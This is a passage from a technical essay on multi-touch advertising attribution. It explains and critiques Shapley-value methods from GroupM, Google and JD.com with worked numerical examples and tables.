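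| Journey | Revenue | Video | Email | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Video, search | 90 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Video, email, search | 120 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 270 | 85 | 40 | 145 |

The original formula gives the same answer. Search adds 60 if it joins first, 150 after the video, 60 after the email and 270 after both. Weighted by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, these contributions sum to 20 + 25 + 10 + 90 = 145.

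Suppose the search ads have no effect on anyone. All three people had already chosen their shoes, typed the shop's name into a search engine and clicked the first link, which was an ad. Without the ad, they would have clicked the next link and spent the same amount. Every entry in the table would stay the same, and search would still get the largest credit. This would also be true if the search ads had caused all three purchases.

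Cookie bombing earns credit under this formula. If a cheap banner reaches everybody, it reaches the three buyers, and each of their journeys gains one more channel. The banner is credited with 30 + 30 + 30 = 90, a third of all the revenue, while search falls to 90, the video to 60 and the email to 30. The results are the same even if a million other people saw the banner and bought nothing, because those people are not in the data.

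### Axioms without a counterfactual

The credits still satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms, but a null player is now a channel that no buyer encountered, or whose buyers brought in no revenue. A useless banner that buyers happened to see is not a null player. Satisfying the axioms does not show that the worth function is right, and GroupM's v(S) is generally not the revenue that the shop would earn with only the channels in S.

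Reading this v as a counterfactual requires assuming that each buyer needed every channel in their journey. The shop would then lose the third buyer's 120 if it removed the email, and all its revenue if it removed search. Few marketers believe this about their customers. The opposite assumption, that any one channel in the journey would have been enough, leads to the same credits. *Order Preservation with Dummies in the Museum Pass Problem* (Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2023) studies how to share the income from a pass that admits visitors to many museums. One rule, which Victor Ginsburgh and Israel Zang proposed in 2003, splits the price of each pass equally among the museums its holder visited. They derived it from a worth function that counts a holder towards S if they visited at least one museum in S.

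For the shop, that function assumes that any one of a buyer's channels is enough for the sale. Removing the email or the video would then lose no revenue, and removing search would lose only 60. In each joining order, the revenue from a buyer now goes to the first of that buyer's channels to join instead of the last. Each channel is first as often as it is last, so the credits are again 85, 40 and 145. Two contradictory assumptions about what would happen without a channel therefore produce the same credit, so the credit can't be used to determine which assumption is right.

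The shop with ads A and B shows the same loss of information. All 100 users see both ads and 60 buy, whether the ads help each other or either would work alone. The buyers' records are the same in both cases, so GroupM's formula gives each ad 30 in both. With the true revenue for every set of ads, the Shapley values were 20 and 30 in the first case and 25 each in the second, after subtracting the 10 people who would have bought with no ads. GroupM's formula has no term that subtracts these 10 people. Molina and colleagues assume that the analyst has already removed "spontaneous" purchases, but they mean purchases by people who saw no ad, so someone who saw an ad and would have bought anyway still counts in full.

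Marginal contributions in this game cannot be negative, because each is a sum of revenues. Suppose ad A alone would sell 40 pairs of shoes at a dollar each, and adding ad B drives away ten of those buyers. The remaining 30 saw both ads, so the formula splits their 30 dollars equally and credits B with 15, even though B lost the shop 10. Interaction effects cannot be negative either, so the formula cannot represent two ads that substitute for each other.

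According to Adobe's *Algorithmic attribution*, the company's commercial model also distributes credit for 100 per cent of conversions, using a method based on Harsanyi dividends. If a customer buys after a single step, that step gets full credit, as it would under any of Adobe's other models.

### GroupM's case for the definition

Zhao and colleagues chose this worth function partly because they objected to the 2012 one, which they say defines the worth of the whole campaign by the users who encountered every channel. In their experience users rarely do, so the shares would add up to only a small part of the campaign's revenue.

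This criticism misdescribes the 2012 method. Dalessandro and colleagues calculate credit separately for each group of users, so someone who met two of the 14 channels belongs to a two-channel game. Their simulation supports this. Hardly any simulated user could have met all 14 channels, yet the Shapley credits add up to 42,229 conversions, which is 97 per cent of the 43,326 under last touch, a method that credits every conversion.

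The other objection is stronger. The 2012 method compares different groups of people, and a group that saw an extra ad may convert less often for reasons unrelated to the ad, which can make marginal contributions negative. This can't happen with GroupM's formula, because every buyer counted in v(S) is also counted in v(S ∪ {j}). But GroupM avoids bad comparisons between users only by not comparing users at all. A negative estimate may indicate confounding or an ad that puts people off, and an analyst would want to know about either.

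Zhao and colleagues also suggest that, without budget limits, the advertising plan with the highest total value gives every channel its highest credit. The shop is a counterexample. If the useless banner attracts one new buyer, who sees nothing else and spends 10, total revenue rises from 270 to 280, but search's credit drops from 145 to 90.

The definition is convenient because it requires only the buyers' journeys, which most firms have, and no estimates for sets of channels that no user encountered.

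### Eighteen channels in three months

The test campaign ran online for three months over 18 channels: 15 publishers (websites that sell ad space), one demand-side platform (DSP, software that buys ad space automatically) and two paid search channels. The data contain 153,814 revenue observations worth about $14.3 million.

On an ordinary PC, the simplified formula cut the computing time from 17 hours to about 2 minutes, with similar numerical results. With twenty channels, the original formula loops over 1,048,576 sets of channels for every channel, while the simplified one needs only the sets that some buyer encountered. This speedup is specific to this worth function. If v(S) came from experiments or from a model of user behaviour, the analyst would still need a value for every set.

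Paid search received 47.0 per cent of the credit, the DSP 40.4 and the publishers 12.6. The choice of formula can have had little effect on these shares. The paper lists revenue of $2.2 million for publishers, $6.2 million for the DSP and $6.8 million for search. These sum to $0.8 million more than the campaign total, presumably because buyers who encountered two categories are counted in both. If so, at most 5.4 per cent of the revenue came from people who encountered more than one category, and last touch would have divided the rest the same way.

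Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt the figure for search. They suspect that many of its buyers were "loyal" customers, or had seen advertising offline, and were already willing to buy when their recorded journey began. They therefore drop buyers with short journeys, and search's share falls to 24.4 per cent among those who encountered more than two channels. The share depends heavily on which buyers the analyst keeps, but dropping short journeys does not remove confounding. A loyal customer may see many ads before buying, especially if retargeted, and the filter excludes a newcomer persuaded by one search ad.

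### Credit by position

Marketers often believe that some channels introduce a product while others close the sale. For this reason Zhao and colleagues add an "ordered Shapley value". Within each set T they separate the buyers by the position i at which they met channel j, and call the revenue of each group $R^i_j(T)$. The channel's credit at that position is

$$\phi_j^i = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{R^i_j(T)}{|T|}$$

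If a buyer met the channel more than once, the formula splits the channel's share evenly over those positions. Summing over all positions gives the same $\phi_j$ as before.

The order of the journey therefore affects only where a channel's credit appears in the report, not how much it gets. In the shop, if the third buyer had encountered search first and the video last, 40 of the video's credit would move from position one to position three, and its total would stay at 85. The formula would still split credit equally if an experiment proved that the email works only after the video.

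Molina and colleagues formalize the ordered version and show that a position's credit depends only on the revenue and length of the journeys that reach it. Each position in a three-step journey gets a third of that journey's revenue, whatever happened there. In the shop, the three positions get 145, 85 and 40. Later positions can never get more than earlier ones in this version, since every journey that reaches a later position also reaches the earlier ones.

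In GroupM's campaign the first position received 91.59 per cent of the credit and the second 6.76, mostly because journeys were short. The first step of a journey with more than one position can get at most half the revenue, so at least 83 per cent of the revenue must have come from journeys with a single position. The first position's high share is therefore weak evidence that first-touch attribution, which gives everything to the first step, fits the data well, a possibility Zhao and colleagues raise. When they drop the buyers who encountered only one channel, search's credit at the first position falls from 43.76 per cent to 8.25.

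In the longer journeys, the second position gets 39 per cent of the credit, while the first and third get 25 per cent each. Zhao and colleagues remark that credit fluctuates along these journeys. Their rule for repeat visits is a likely cause. If a journey goes from the DSP to search and back to the DSP, each channel gets half the revenue, but the DSP's half is split between positions one and three, so the three positions get a quarter, a half and a quarter. The DSP's credit fits this pattern, at 14.05 per cent for position one, 7.59 for position two and 13.94 for position three.

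Molina and colleagues treat repeats differently, giving a channel one share for each appearance. In their example, channel 2's credit rises from 40 to 45 because it appears twice in one journey. They see it as an advantage that a channel never loses credit by appearing again while the revenue stays the same. But the rule also lets a channel raise its share by showing more ads that sell nothing, which is a problem for an advertiser worried about cookie bombing.

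Practitioners infer a channel's role from the positions where it earns credit. On its engineering blog, the advertising-technology company DeltaX describes one channel as very instrumental towards the end of journeys because 78 per cent of its credit falls on the last step. That percentage shows where the channel's ads appeared, and it would be just as high for a search ad that people click on their way to a purchase they have already decided to make. To check a model, DeltaX recommends changing the advertising in line with the model's results and watching what happens to sales.

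## Google's data-driven attribution and the criticism from its own researchers

GroupM's formula leaves out everyone who saw ads and did not buy. Google's "data-driven attribution" uses their journeys too. Google introduced it in the paid version of Google Analytics, its website-measurement service, where customers could already compare several attribution models. In AdExchanger's *Google Goes After Data Driven Attribution To Upend Last Click Modeling*, a Google product manager explains that the company had been in no position to recommend one of them, and that the new model would estimate from data how to divide credit.

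Google's *Data-Driven Attribution methodology* describes a method with two stages. The first uses the journeys of buyers and non-buyers to estimate how likely a user is to convert after a given sequence of steps. The second uses those probabilities as the worth function and divides credit for each conversion by Shapley value among channels such as organic search (unpaid search results), display (banner ads) and email. To value a step, the algorithm compares users whose journeys include it with similar users whose journeys don't.

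Google models display before paid search separately from paid search before display, so a channel's credit can depend on when it appeared. GroupM's ordered version only divides a fixed amount of credit by position. In the shop example, the Shapley values of 20 for A and 30 for B apply to journeys in which A comes first. If showing B first brings in 45 instead of 60, the values for journeys in that order are 12.5 for A and 22.5 for B.

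This sensitivity to order comes from the first stage, which estimates a separate conversion probability for each ordered sequence of channels. Google attributes it to comparing all the permutations of the steps, but those are only hypothetical orders in which the steps are added. Estimating by sequence takes more data, because three channels form eight sets but 16 ordered sequences, counting the empty one.

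An older edition of Google's *Data-driven attribution methodology*, for the service then called AdWords, applies the same two stages to clicks on paid search ads.

### One comparison where four are needed

In Google's example of the Analytics method, users who encounter organic search, display and email have a 3 per cent chance of converting. Without display, the chance drops to 2 per cent. Google calls the 50 per cent increase from display "the basis for attribution".

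The drop of one percentage point is display's leave-one-out effect. Display's Shapley value also depends on how much it adds by itself, with only organic search, and with only email, and Google's example doesn't include these amounts. The table shows three sets of invented probabilities that are all consistent with Google's two figures. For simplicity, they are set so that nobody converts without any of the channels.

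| Channels present | Conversions per 100 users, case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Display | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Organic search, display | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Display, email | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Organic search, email | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Display's Shapley value** | **1** | **0.33** | **1.33** |

Display's share of the three conversions is 33 per cent in the first case, 11 per cent in the second, where it works only alongside both other channels, and 44 per cent in the third, where it is strong on its own. The 50 per cent increase is not a share of credit, because in the first case each channel raises the chance of converting from 2 to 3 per cent, and the three increases add up to 150 per cent.

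### Ads that lead to later visits and searches

Even with all the comparisons, the Shapley value is only as good as the probabilities from the first stage. *Toward Improving Digital Attribution Model Accuracy* (2016), by the Google researchers Sapp and Vaver, examines "matched-pairs" methods, which use the Shapley value and estimate an ad's effect by comparing two groups of users. One group saw the ad and the other did not, but their journeys otherwise contain the same steps before and after the point where the ad appeared.

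Matching on later steps hides any effect the ad has through them. Suppose a banner raises visits to a shop's website from 100 to 300 among 10,000 people, and one visitor in ten buys, with or without the banner. Purchases rise from 10 to 30. But a matched comparison of visitors who saw the banner with visitors who didn't gives the banner no credit, because a tenth of each group bought. The comparison estimates the leave-one-out effect, which holds later steps as they were, whereas the shop would lose the total effect if it dropped the banner.

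Sapp and Vaver tested this on 10 million simulated users with a single kind of display ad. They used a simulator they had built with colleagues and described in *DASS*. Its users move with set probabilities between activities such as searching, visiting the advertiser's site and buying, and ads change those probabilities. Running the simulation again with a channel switched off gives that channel's true effect, the number of conversions lost.

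When the ads only made visitors to the site more likely to buy, the matched-pairs credit was close to the truth. When the ads instead prompted more searches and visits, the method missed most of the conversions they caused, and the gap grew as the ads became more effective. The second kind of ad seems more realistic, and Sapp and Vaver also think the first may apply less to digital advertising.

Simple rules do no better on such ads. In an example from Sapp and colleagues, display ads caused 5,505 conversions. Last touch credited them with 100, first touch with 10,669 and equal shares with 6,032. The equal-shares figure was close only by coincidence. When Sapp and colleagues varied the strength of the ads, equal shares gave too much credit at some levels and too little at others.

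Sapp and Vaver propose matching only on the steps before the ad, as an experimenter would, and letting later steps differ. Their "upstream" method tracked the rise in conversions as the ads became stronger, but its estimates were too high by a constant amount. This happened because the records include only people who did something observable, such as visiting the site or seeing an ad. When someone's first recorded step is an ad, the comparable people who saw no ad and did nothing are missing from the data. Adding those people back, which is possible only in a simulation, made the estimates match the true values.

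The method still had two problems. Sapp and Vaver had half the users begin with a search. These users were more interested in the product but might never reach a page that shows display ads, so they raised purchases in the group without ads, and the method underestimated the ads' effect. When advertisers aimed the ads at likely buyers, the method overestimated it. Sapp and Vaver suggest using logs of lost ad auctions, which identify people an advertiser tried to reach but did not.

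### Credit without a definition

In *A Causal Framework for Digital Attribution* (2018), Kelly, Vaver and Koehler, also at Google, argue that nobody has defined "credit" in a principled way. An advertiser may use the same last-click figures to judge a whole campaign, to divide money between campaigns and to decide what to bid for one ad. These are different questions, and a method that doesn't state which one it is meant to answer may suit none of them.

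Google's researchers also object to four requirements that advertisers place on attribution reports. Credits must add up to all reported conversions, no credit may be negative, interactions between ads get no credit of their own, and journeys without a conversion get no credit.

If credits must add up to all conversions, they can be correct only when the recorded journey contains everything that led to the purchase. Kelly and colleagues give the extreme case of people who see only ads and buy for unrelated reasons. The attribution report still divides their purchases among the ads. Providers hope that unpaid steps, such as typing in the shop's address, will absorb the credit for purchases that would have happened without the ads, but many journeys contain no such step.

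The ban on negative credit assumes that ads never make anyone less likely to convert, and it also biases the estimates. Suppose an ad has no effect, but by chance its measured effect is +2 conversions half the time and −2 the other half. The average is correctly zero, but replacing −2 with 0 gives the ad an average credit of 1.

Kelly and colleagues read the third requirement as an assumption that ads work independently, because otherwise their separate effects would not add up to the joint effect. The Shapley value does not need this assumption, since it allows for interactions and splits their effects among the ads.

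### Switching one channel on or off

Kelly and colleagues choose to estimate the difference in conversions between running a channel and switching it off while all the others keep running. An advertiser can actually switch the channel off, and can weigh the difference against what the channel costs. The difference is the channel's total effect because later steps can change in response.

Let Z be the position in a user's journey at which the channel's first ad appears, with Z = 0 if none does. Let $C_j$ be the number of times the user would convert if the first ad came at position j, and $C_0$ the number with no ad from the channel. The effect per user is

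$$\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{J} p_j\,\Delta_j, \qquad \Delta_j = E[C_j - C_0 \mid Z = j]$$

where $p_j$ is the share of users whose first ad comes at position j, and J is the longest possible journey. If 10 per cent of users first see a search ad at position two, where it adds 0.03 conversions each, and 5 per cent first see it at position three, where it adds 0.06, then Δ = 0.003 + 0.003 = 0.006, or six conversions per 1,000 users.

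To estimate $\Delta_j$, Kelly and colleagues group users by the steps before the ad. In their example, 100 people visited the advertiser's site, saw a display ad and then saw a search ad, and ten converted. Another 500 began the same way but never saw a search ad, and 20 converted. The estimated effect is 10/100 − 20/500 = 0.06, so about six of the ten conversions in the first group happened because of the search ad. Repeating this for every opening sequence and every position gives Δ.

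The estimate assumes that the users are a random sample and that one user's ads don't affect another's purchases. It also assumes that a channel affects only people who see its ads, so someone who missed them behaves as if the channel were off. Finally, it assumes that the order of steps matters but the time between them doesn't, so an ad from an hour ago counts the same as one from last month. Kelly and colleagues made this last assumption mainly to keep the explanation simple.

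The least plausible assumption is that, among people with the same earlier steps, nothing that affects buying also affects who sees the ad. Kelly and colleagues concede that the assumption generally fails, because advertisers target ads by age, location and other facts missing from the journey data.

They also correct for the missing people in Sapp and Vaver's method. Since observation starts at an arbitrary moment, an ad at position one is probably a later step in a journey that began before recording did. They therefore set $\Delta_1$ to the average of the effects at later positions, weighted by how many users first saw the ad at each. In the same simulator, the corrected estimates fell within the 95 per cent interval around the truth, both for ads that changed browsing and for ads that only changed the chance of buying. The method was still biased for targeted ads, and the bias grew with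 the targeting. They say only better data can remove this bias.

In *Attribution Model Evaluation*, Singh, Vaver and colleagues used the simulator to compare this method with three simple rules and a matched-pairs method, for which they cite Google's Analytics documentation. Each score is the average gap between a channel's estimated and true shares of conversions, divided by the standard error of the true share. The table gives five of the ten groups of tests and the overall average.

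| Test | Last touch | Equal shares | Matched pairs (Shapley-based) | Upstream matching (Kelly and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ads that people click | 1.07 | 0.94 | 4.01 | 1.10 |
| Search clicks that lead to later visits | 2.98 | 1.47 | 7.68 | 1.23 |
| Display ads that lead to later visits | 7.54 | 4.54 | 5.97 | 1.05 |
| Two kinds of search ad | 0.76 | 1.43 | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Targeted display ads | 3.00 | 3.29 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
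| **All ten groups** | **3.38** | **4.03** | **3.92** | **1.07** |

On average, the Shapley-based method did slightly worse than last touch. First touch did worst, at 8.76. Six of the ten groups had only one paid channel, so splitting interactions between ads cannot explain most of the errors. For display ads, Singh and colleagues say the errors come from matching on later steps, and Sapp and Vaver gave the same explanation.

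The comparison favoured upstream matching because it took the on/off effect as the true answer, and upstream matching estimates that effect. Singh and colleagues also left out situations that no model could handle, including two search channels that compete for the same searches. If the shop switches off one of them, the other's ads appear instead and sales may not change. This is the shop's second case, in which either ad suffices. An on/off effect of zero could mean that the channel is useless or that the other one replaces it.

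### The objection to Shapley, and the experiment behind it

Kelly and colleagues consider the Shapley value "less actionable" than the on/off effect. The Shapley value averages a channel's effects across many combinations of the other channels, but an advertiser can run only one combination at a time.

The reply to this criticism is that on/off effects cannot be used to split the total among the ads, because in the shop example they add up to 70 and the ads brought in only 50. Kelly and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a Shapley-like split does provide a systematic way to allocate conversions among channels.

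Singh and colleagues had the same difficulty. To compare on/off effects with models whose credits add up, they scaled the effects to fit the total. They note that this scaling fails when the effects sum to about zero, as they do for useless channels. It also fails when two ads together bring in 50 but either one alone would bring in the same amount.

The reply is weaker for setting a budget, because the next dollar should go wherever it would bring in the most extra revenue. Neither the on/off effect nor the Shapley value measures this, and Singh and colleagues list it as a separate goal.

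In an appendix, Kelly and colleagues describe an experiment that would supply everything the Shapley value needs. In a full factorial experiment, the advertiser tries every combination of channels, each on a different group of users. With two channels there are four groups, and the results fit

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a + \beta_2 b + \beta_{12}\,ab$$

where a and b are 1 if the channel is on and 0 if it is off. When the shop's ads help each other, $\beta_0$ is the baseline of 10, $\beta_1$ = 10 and $\beta_2$ = 20 are what each ad adds alone, and $\beta_{12}$ = 20 is the interaction effect. Because the on/off effects count the interaction twice, Kelly and colleagues propose giving each channel half, which yields the Shapley values of 20 and 30.

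With three channels, each gets its own effect, half of each two-way interaction it belongs to and a third of the three-way interaction. This is identical to Shapley's approach, because the interaction terms are the bonuses in the proof that only the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms. Kelly and colleagues describe the approach only as very much in line with Shapley's.

The experiment therefore makes the worth function measurable, because v(S) is the number of conversions in a group for which only the channels in S are running. Random assignment removes confounding, and the group with no ads provides the baseline. If one channel's ads lead people to another's, the results include that effect too, but they don't determine how to divide credit for it.

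Each added channel doubles the number of groups, and all but one of the groups have at least one channel switched off. Advertisers are reluctant to give up the sales those channels would bring, so Google's researchers did much of their testing in a simulator.

### What Google publishes now

Google researchers Shender, Amini and colleagues (2020) replaced the Shapley split itself in *A Time To Event Framework For Multi-touch Attribution*. Their model estimates a user's conversion rate at each moment, which jumps after an ad and then usually declines. The method adapts survival analysis from medical statistics, so it uses the time between steps and can handle recent users who have not bought yet but still might.

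To assign credit, the researchers start with the rate at the moment of purchase and remove ads one by one, from last to first. Each ad's credit is the resulting fall in the rate. In their example, the rate is 1 with no ads, 2 with only the first, 3 with only the second and 6 with both. Removing the second ad lowers the rate from 6 to 2, so its credit is 4. Removing the first then lowers the rate from 2 to 1, so its credit is 1. The Shapley values are 2 for the first ad and 3 for the second.

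This is the observed-order weighting that Dalessandro and colleagues rejected because it gives the whole interaction effect to the later ad. Shender and colleagues defend it for bidding. When an advertiser bids on the first ad, it does not know whether the user will see a second, so it can reasonably base its bid on the effect the first ad would have by itself. For comparing campaigns afterwards, they think splitting the interaction effect evenly may be better.

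The argument for bidding depends on the advertiser knowing nothing about later ads. If half the people who see A in the shop later see B, and A does not influence which half, showing A to 100 people brings in 10 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.5 = 20. A bid that assumes 10 is then too low. Shender and colleagues acknowledge that more modelling could account for future ads.

Google's current documentation is closer to this paper than to the original method. Google now applies a "legacy" label to the Analytics page that names the Shapley value. A later edition of Google's *Data-driven attribution methodology*, written for Google Ads (formerly AdWords), refers to survival analysis and bases credit on how adding each ad to the journey changes the estimated chance of conversion. Neither that edition nor *Get started with attribution*, Google's current guide for Analytics, mentions the Shapley value.

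Both guides describe training the models on randomised trials, which compare people who saw an ad with similar people in a holdback group, from whom Google withheld it. This improves on matching journeys, because targeting cannot bias a random comparison. However, the trials cover Google's own ads, while the example in the Analytics guide also includes social media and affiliate links (links on other sites that earn a commission). Google does not explain how it removes confounding from the credit these channels receive.

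Google's example still uses the old percentages. A customer has a 3 per cent chance of converting after four steps and a 2 per cent chance without the fourth. Google repeats this comparison for each step and uses the results as weights. The description fits two rules because the example removes the last step. If Google restores each removed step before removing the next, the weights are leave-one-out effects. If it leaves removed steps out, it is using the rule from Shender and colleagues. The table shows the result of each rule for the shop.

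| Rule | Ads help each other: share of A, B | Either ad suffices: share of A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effects as weights | 43%, 57% | no result, since both are zero |
| Removing ads from the last backwards | 20%, 80% | 100%, 0% |
| Shapley value | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% |

Google lists some of the model's inputs, including the time between a step and the conversion, the device type, and the number and order of ads. It does not publish the formula that turns them into credit. Under the old method, customers could see and download the weight for each channel and position in a report called the Model Explorer. The current guides mention only reports that compare the results of different models.

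This matters more now because advertisers have fewer alternatives. Google removed the first-click, equal-share, time-decay and position-based rules from Analytics in November 2023, leaving the data-driven model and two versions of last click. According to Google's *About data-driven attribution*, the data-driven model is the default for most kinds of conversion in Google Ads, and advertisers can use it with any number of conversions. Google recommends at least 200 conversions and 2,000 ad interactions in 30 days, and says the results may match last click, depending on the data available.

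Google illustrates the model with a New York tour company. People who click an ad for "Bike tour New York" and later one for "Bike tour Brooklyn waterfront" buy more often than people who click only the second, so the model moves credit to the first. But people who click both ads may already be more interested in bike tours. Unless the comparison uses a holdback group, it cannot separate that interest from the effect of the first ad.

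Advertisers can still calculate a Shapley split with the Shapley value functions that Google has added to Ads Data Hub, a service for analysing their own campaign data. Google recommends attribution for day-to-day measurement, and suggests that businesses ready to go beyond this use randomised experiments to set channel budgets.

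## JD.com's system, which treats each ad position on each day as a player

JD.com, a Chinese online retailer that also sells advertising, has published a formula for assigning credit to ads, whereas Google lists some inputs to its current attribution model but keeps the formula private. In *Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network*, Ruihuan Du, Yu Zhong, Harikesh Nair, Bo Cui and Ryan Shou describe a system that divides orders among the ads that came before them. In a typical 15-day period, the system covered about 300 million users, 160,000 brands and 80 billion ad views.

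A neural network first learns to predict whether a user will buy a given brand on a given day. A Shapley calculation then uses those predictions as its worth function. It divides credit only for the predicted increase in the user's chance of buying, compared with seeing none of the brand's ads.

The network is recurrent, meaning that it processes one day at a time and carries forward a summary of earlier days. The inputs for each day are the number of ads the user saw from the brand and from its rivals at each ad position (a place where ads appear, such as the top of the app's home page) and an average price for each brand. The user's characteristics enter separately and raise or lower the predicted chance of buying, whatever ads the user saw.

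Du and colleagues chose this kind of network because the effect of an ad can depend on earlier ads and fade over time. The network can also learn how much repeated views of a banner add, whereas GroupM's formula treats one view and fifty views alike.

### Three pairs and eight predictions

Each player in JD.com's game is a pair, consisting of one ad position and one day. For an order on day T, let N be the set of n pairs at which the buyer saw the brand's ads. The worth of a subset S is

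$$w(S) = E[Y \mid S] - E[Y \mid \varnothing]$$

where Y is 1 if the user buys the brand on day T and 0 otherwise, and ∅ stands for a journey with none of the brand's ads. The credit for position k on day t is the Shapley value of that pair:

$$\varrho_{k,t} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{(k,t)\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[w(S \cup \{(k,t)\}) - w(S)\bigr]$$

The system predicts purchases for a subset S of position-day pairs by keeping the brand's ad counts for the pairs in S and setting the brand's other ad counts to zero, which is called masking. Rivals' ads, prices and the user's characteristics keep their recorded values.

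Du and colleagues illustrate masking with a user who bought on day 3. On day 2, the user saw four of the brand's ads at position 1 and seven at position 2. On day 3, the user saw four more at position 1. The user also saw ten ads for a rival brand, which masking leaves unchanged. In the table, position 1 is a home-page banner and position 2 is a search ad. The chances of buying are invented, because the paper's example gives only the masked inputs.

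| Pairs in S | Ad counts given to the network (banner day 2, search day 2, banner day 3) | Predicted chance of buying | w(S), in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 2% | 0 |
| Banner day 2 | 4, 0, 0 | 3% | 1 |
| Search day 2 | 0, 7, 0 | 3% | 1 |
| Banner day 3 | 0, 0, 4 | 5% | 3 |
| Banner day 2, search day 2 | 4, 7, 0 | 4% | 2 |
| Banner day 2, banner day 3 | 4, 0, 4 | 6% | 4 |
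| Search day 2, banner day 3 | 0, 7, 4 | 8% | 6 |
| All three | 4, 7, 4 | 12% | 10 |

The day-3 banner adds 3 points if it joins first, 3 after the day-2 banner, 5 after the search ad and 8 after both. Weighting these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding them gives it a credit of 5 points. The same calculation gives 2 points to the day-2 banner and 3 to the search ad, and the three credits sum to the full rise of 10. Summing over days gives the banner position 7 points and the search position 3.

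The two sets of banner ads earn different credit, despite having the same position and number of views, because they appeared on different days. A game whose players are channels cannot account for this difference. When each player is a pair of an ad position and a day, the shop's ad A on Monday and ad B on Wednesday form a different set from B on Monday and A on Wednesday, so the network can predict 60 purchases for one journey and 45 for the other.

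*TempShap* (2026), a method for explaining forecasts, also treats each input at each time step as a player. Masking an input at all time steps at once would hide which step mattered. TempShap replaces a masked value with its average in the training data. JD.com uses zero, which is easier to interpret because it means the user saw no ads in that position that day.

The choice of players also changes a position's total credit. If the banner were a single player covering both days, it would get 6.5 points and the search ad 3.5. The difference comes from 3 points that arise only when all three pairs are present. Each pair gets a third of these points, so the banner gets two thirds for its two days, but as a single player it would get half. Spreading ads over more days can therefore increase a position's share of an interaction effect, even if the ads sell no more.

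The system accounts for the order of ads across days but not within a day. A user who saw a banner in the morning and a search ad in the afternoon has the same counts for that day as one who saw them in the reverse order. Daily counts also cannot show whether an ad on the day of purchase appeared before or after the purchase.

### Sampling orders for long journeys

An exact Shapley value for n pairs of ad position and day requires 2ⁿ predictions, which is more than a billion for thirty pairs. JD.com's phone data contain 301 ad positions over 15 days, or 4,515 possible pairs, and phone buyers saw an average of 202 ads for Huawei alone. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is "#P-hard" for general games, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

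For each order, JD.com's algorithm takes these steps:

1. If the journey has few pairs, calculate the Shapley values exactly.
2. Otherwise, draw a fixed number of random joining orders and average each pair's marginal contribution over them.
3. Multiply all the credits by a common factor so that they sum to the predicted rise over the baseline.
4. Add up each position's credits over the days.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, estimates from random orders are correct on average, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders drawn. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many orders.

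Suppose the system drew only two of the six possible orders in the example. In one, the day-2 banner joins first, then the search ad, then the day-3 banner. In the other, the day-3 banner joins first, then the day-2 banner, then the search ad. The average contributions are 1 for the day-2 banner, 3.5 for the search ad and 5.5 for the day-3 banner, compared with exact values of 2, 3 and 5. The total is still 10, as it is for any joining order. Rescaling only keeps that total correct, so it cannot fix the errors in how the total is divided among the ads.

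Du and colleagues timed the method on 6,000 orders. Exact calculation processed 4.2 orders a minute, sampling 88.9, and a mixture of the two 101.2. The mixture is fastest because exact calculation needs fewer predictions than sampling for short journeys. On the same computers, the 175,937 phone orders from a single day would take about 29 days with exact calculation and 29 hours with the mixture, so daily reports would need a bigger cluster.

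The reported error is 0.3190 for sampling alone and 0.0064 for the mixture. This error measure compares the total credit for each order, before rescaling, with the exact total. Sampled orderings should reproduce that total exactly, as they do in the example, so the 0.3190 presumably has another cause. The measure also does not show the error in individual ads' credit, which sampling does cause.

### Results for phones

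The published results come from 15 days of phone sales in 2017. The data cover 75.8 million users who saw at least one phone ad, 2.1 million of whom bought a phone, and about 7.2 billion ad views for 31 brands.

About 71 per cent of the Huawei purchases that the network predicted took place, but it predicted only 34 per cent of all Huawei purchases. For Vivo, a smaller brand, it predicted only 12 per cent of purchases. The network ranked likely buyers better than a logistic regression did, but the regression used only the ads and prices of the same day. The comparison therefore shows that data from earlier days help to predict purchases, but not that a recurrent network is needed to use them.

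For each order, Du and colleagues calculated how much of the predicted chance of buying came from the brand's ads. The share ranged from almost none to almost all. The median credit was about a quarter of the incremental benefit from advertising. When they grouped orders by the ad position that the buyer clicked last, no position averaged more than 60 per cent, whereas last-click attribution would give that position all the credit. Ads on the cart and payment pages, which tend to get a lot of credit under last-click attribution, received little.

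Some ad positions earned more credit than others that had more views. Du and colleagues take this as a hint that advertisers could spend their money better, although credit does not measure what one more ad would add.

The way the system combines orders is also a problem. Each position's reported share is its total credit across a brand's orders that day, divided by the total credit of all positions. In the published formula, each order contributes the predicted rise in the chance of buying. But these orders took place, and the probability that such an order depended on the ads is that rise divided by the full predicted chance of buying, assuming that ads never discourage anyone from buying.

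The formula's split of credit can differ greatly from each channel's share of the extra sales. Suppose 1,000 regular customers see only search ads and buy with a probability of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent without the ads. Another 5,000 newcomers see only banners and buy with a probability of 2 per cent, or zero without them. Search ads cause 100 of the regulars' 500 orders, and banners cause all 100 of the newcomers' orders. The formula adds 0.10 for each search order and 0.02 for each banner order, for totals of 50 and 2, so search gets 96 per cent of the credit though it causes half of the extra sales. Dividing each rise in probability by the full predicted probability would give each channel 100. Du and colleagues calculate this ratio for a chart but do not use it in the credit formula.

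The system also defines the outcome as a purchase on one particular day, so an ad that brings forward a purchase from next week gets the same credit as one that creates a new sale.

### Journeys outside the data

Masking produces journeys that may never occur. Every credit depends on a baseline prediction, made with all of the brand's ads masked. For a buyer who visited JD.com daily and saw hundreds of phone ads, the network has to predict what that person would have done after seeing all the rivals' ads and none from Huawei, the largest brand. Few real users have such a journey, so the prediction is largely an extrapolation.

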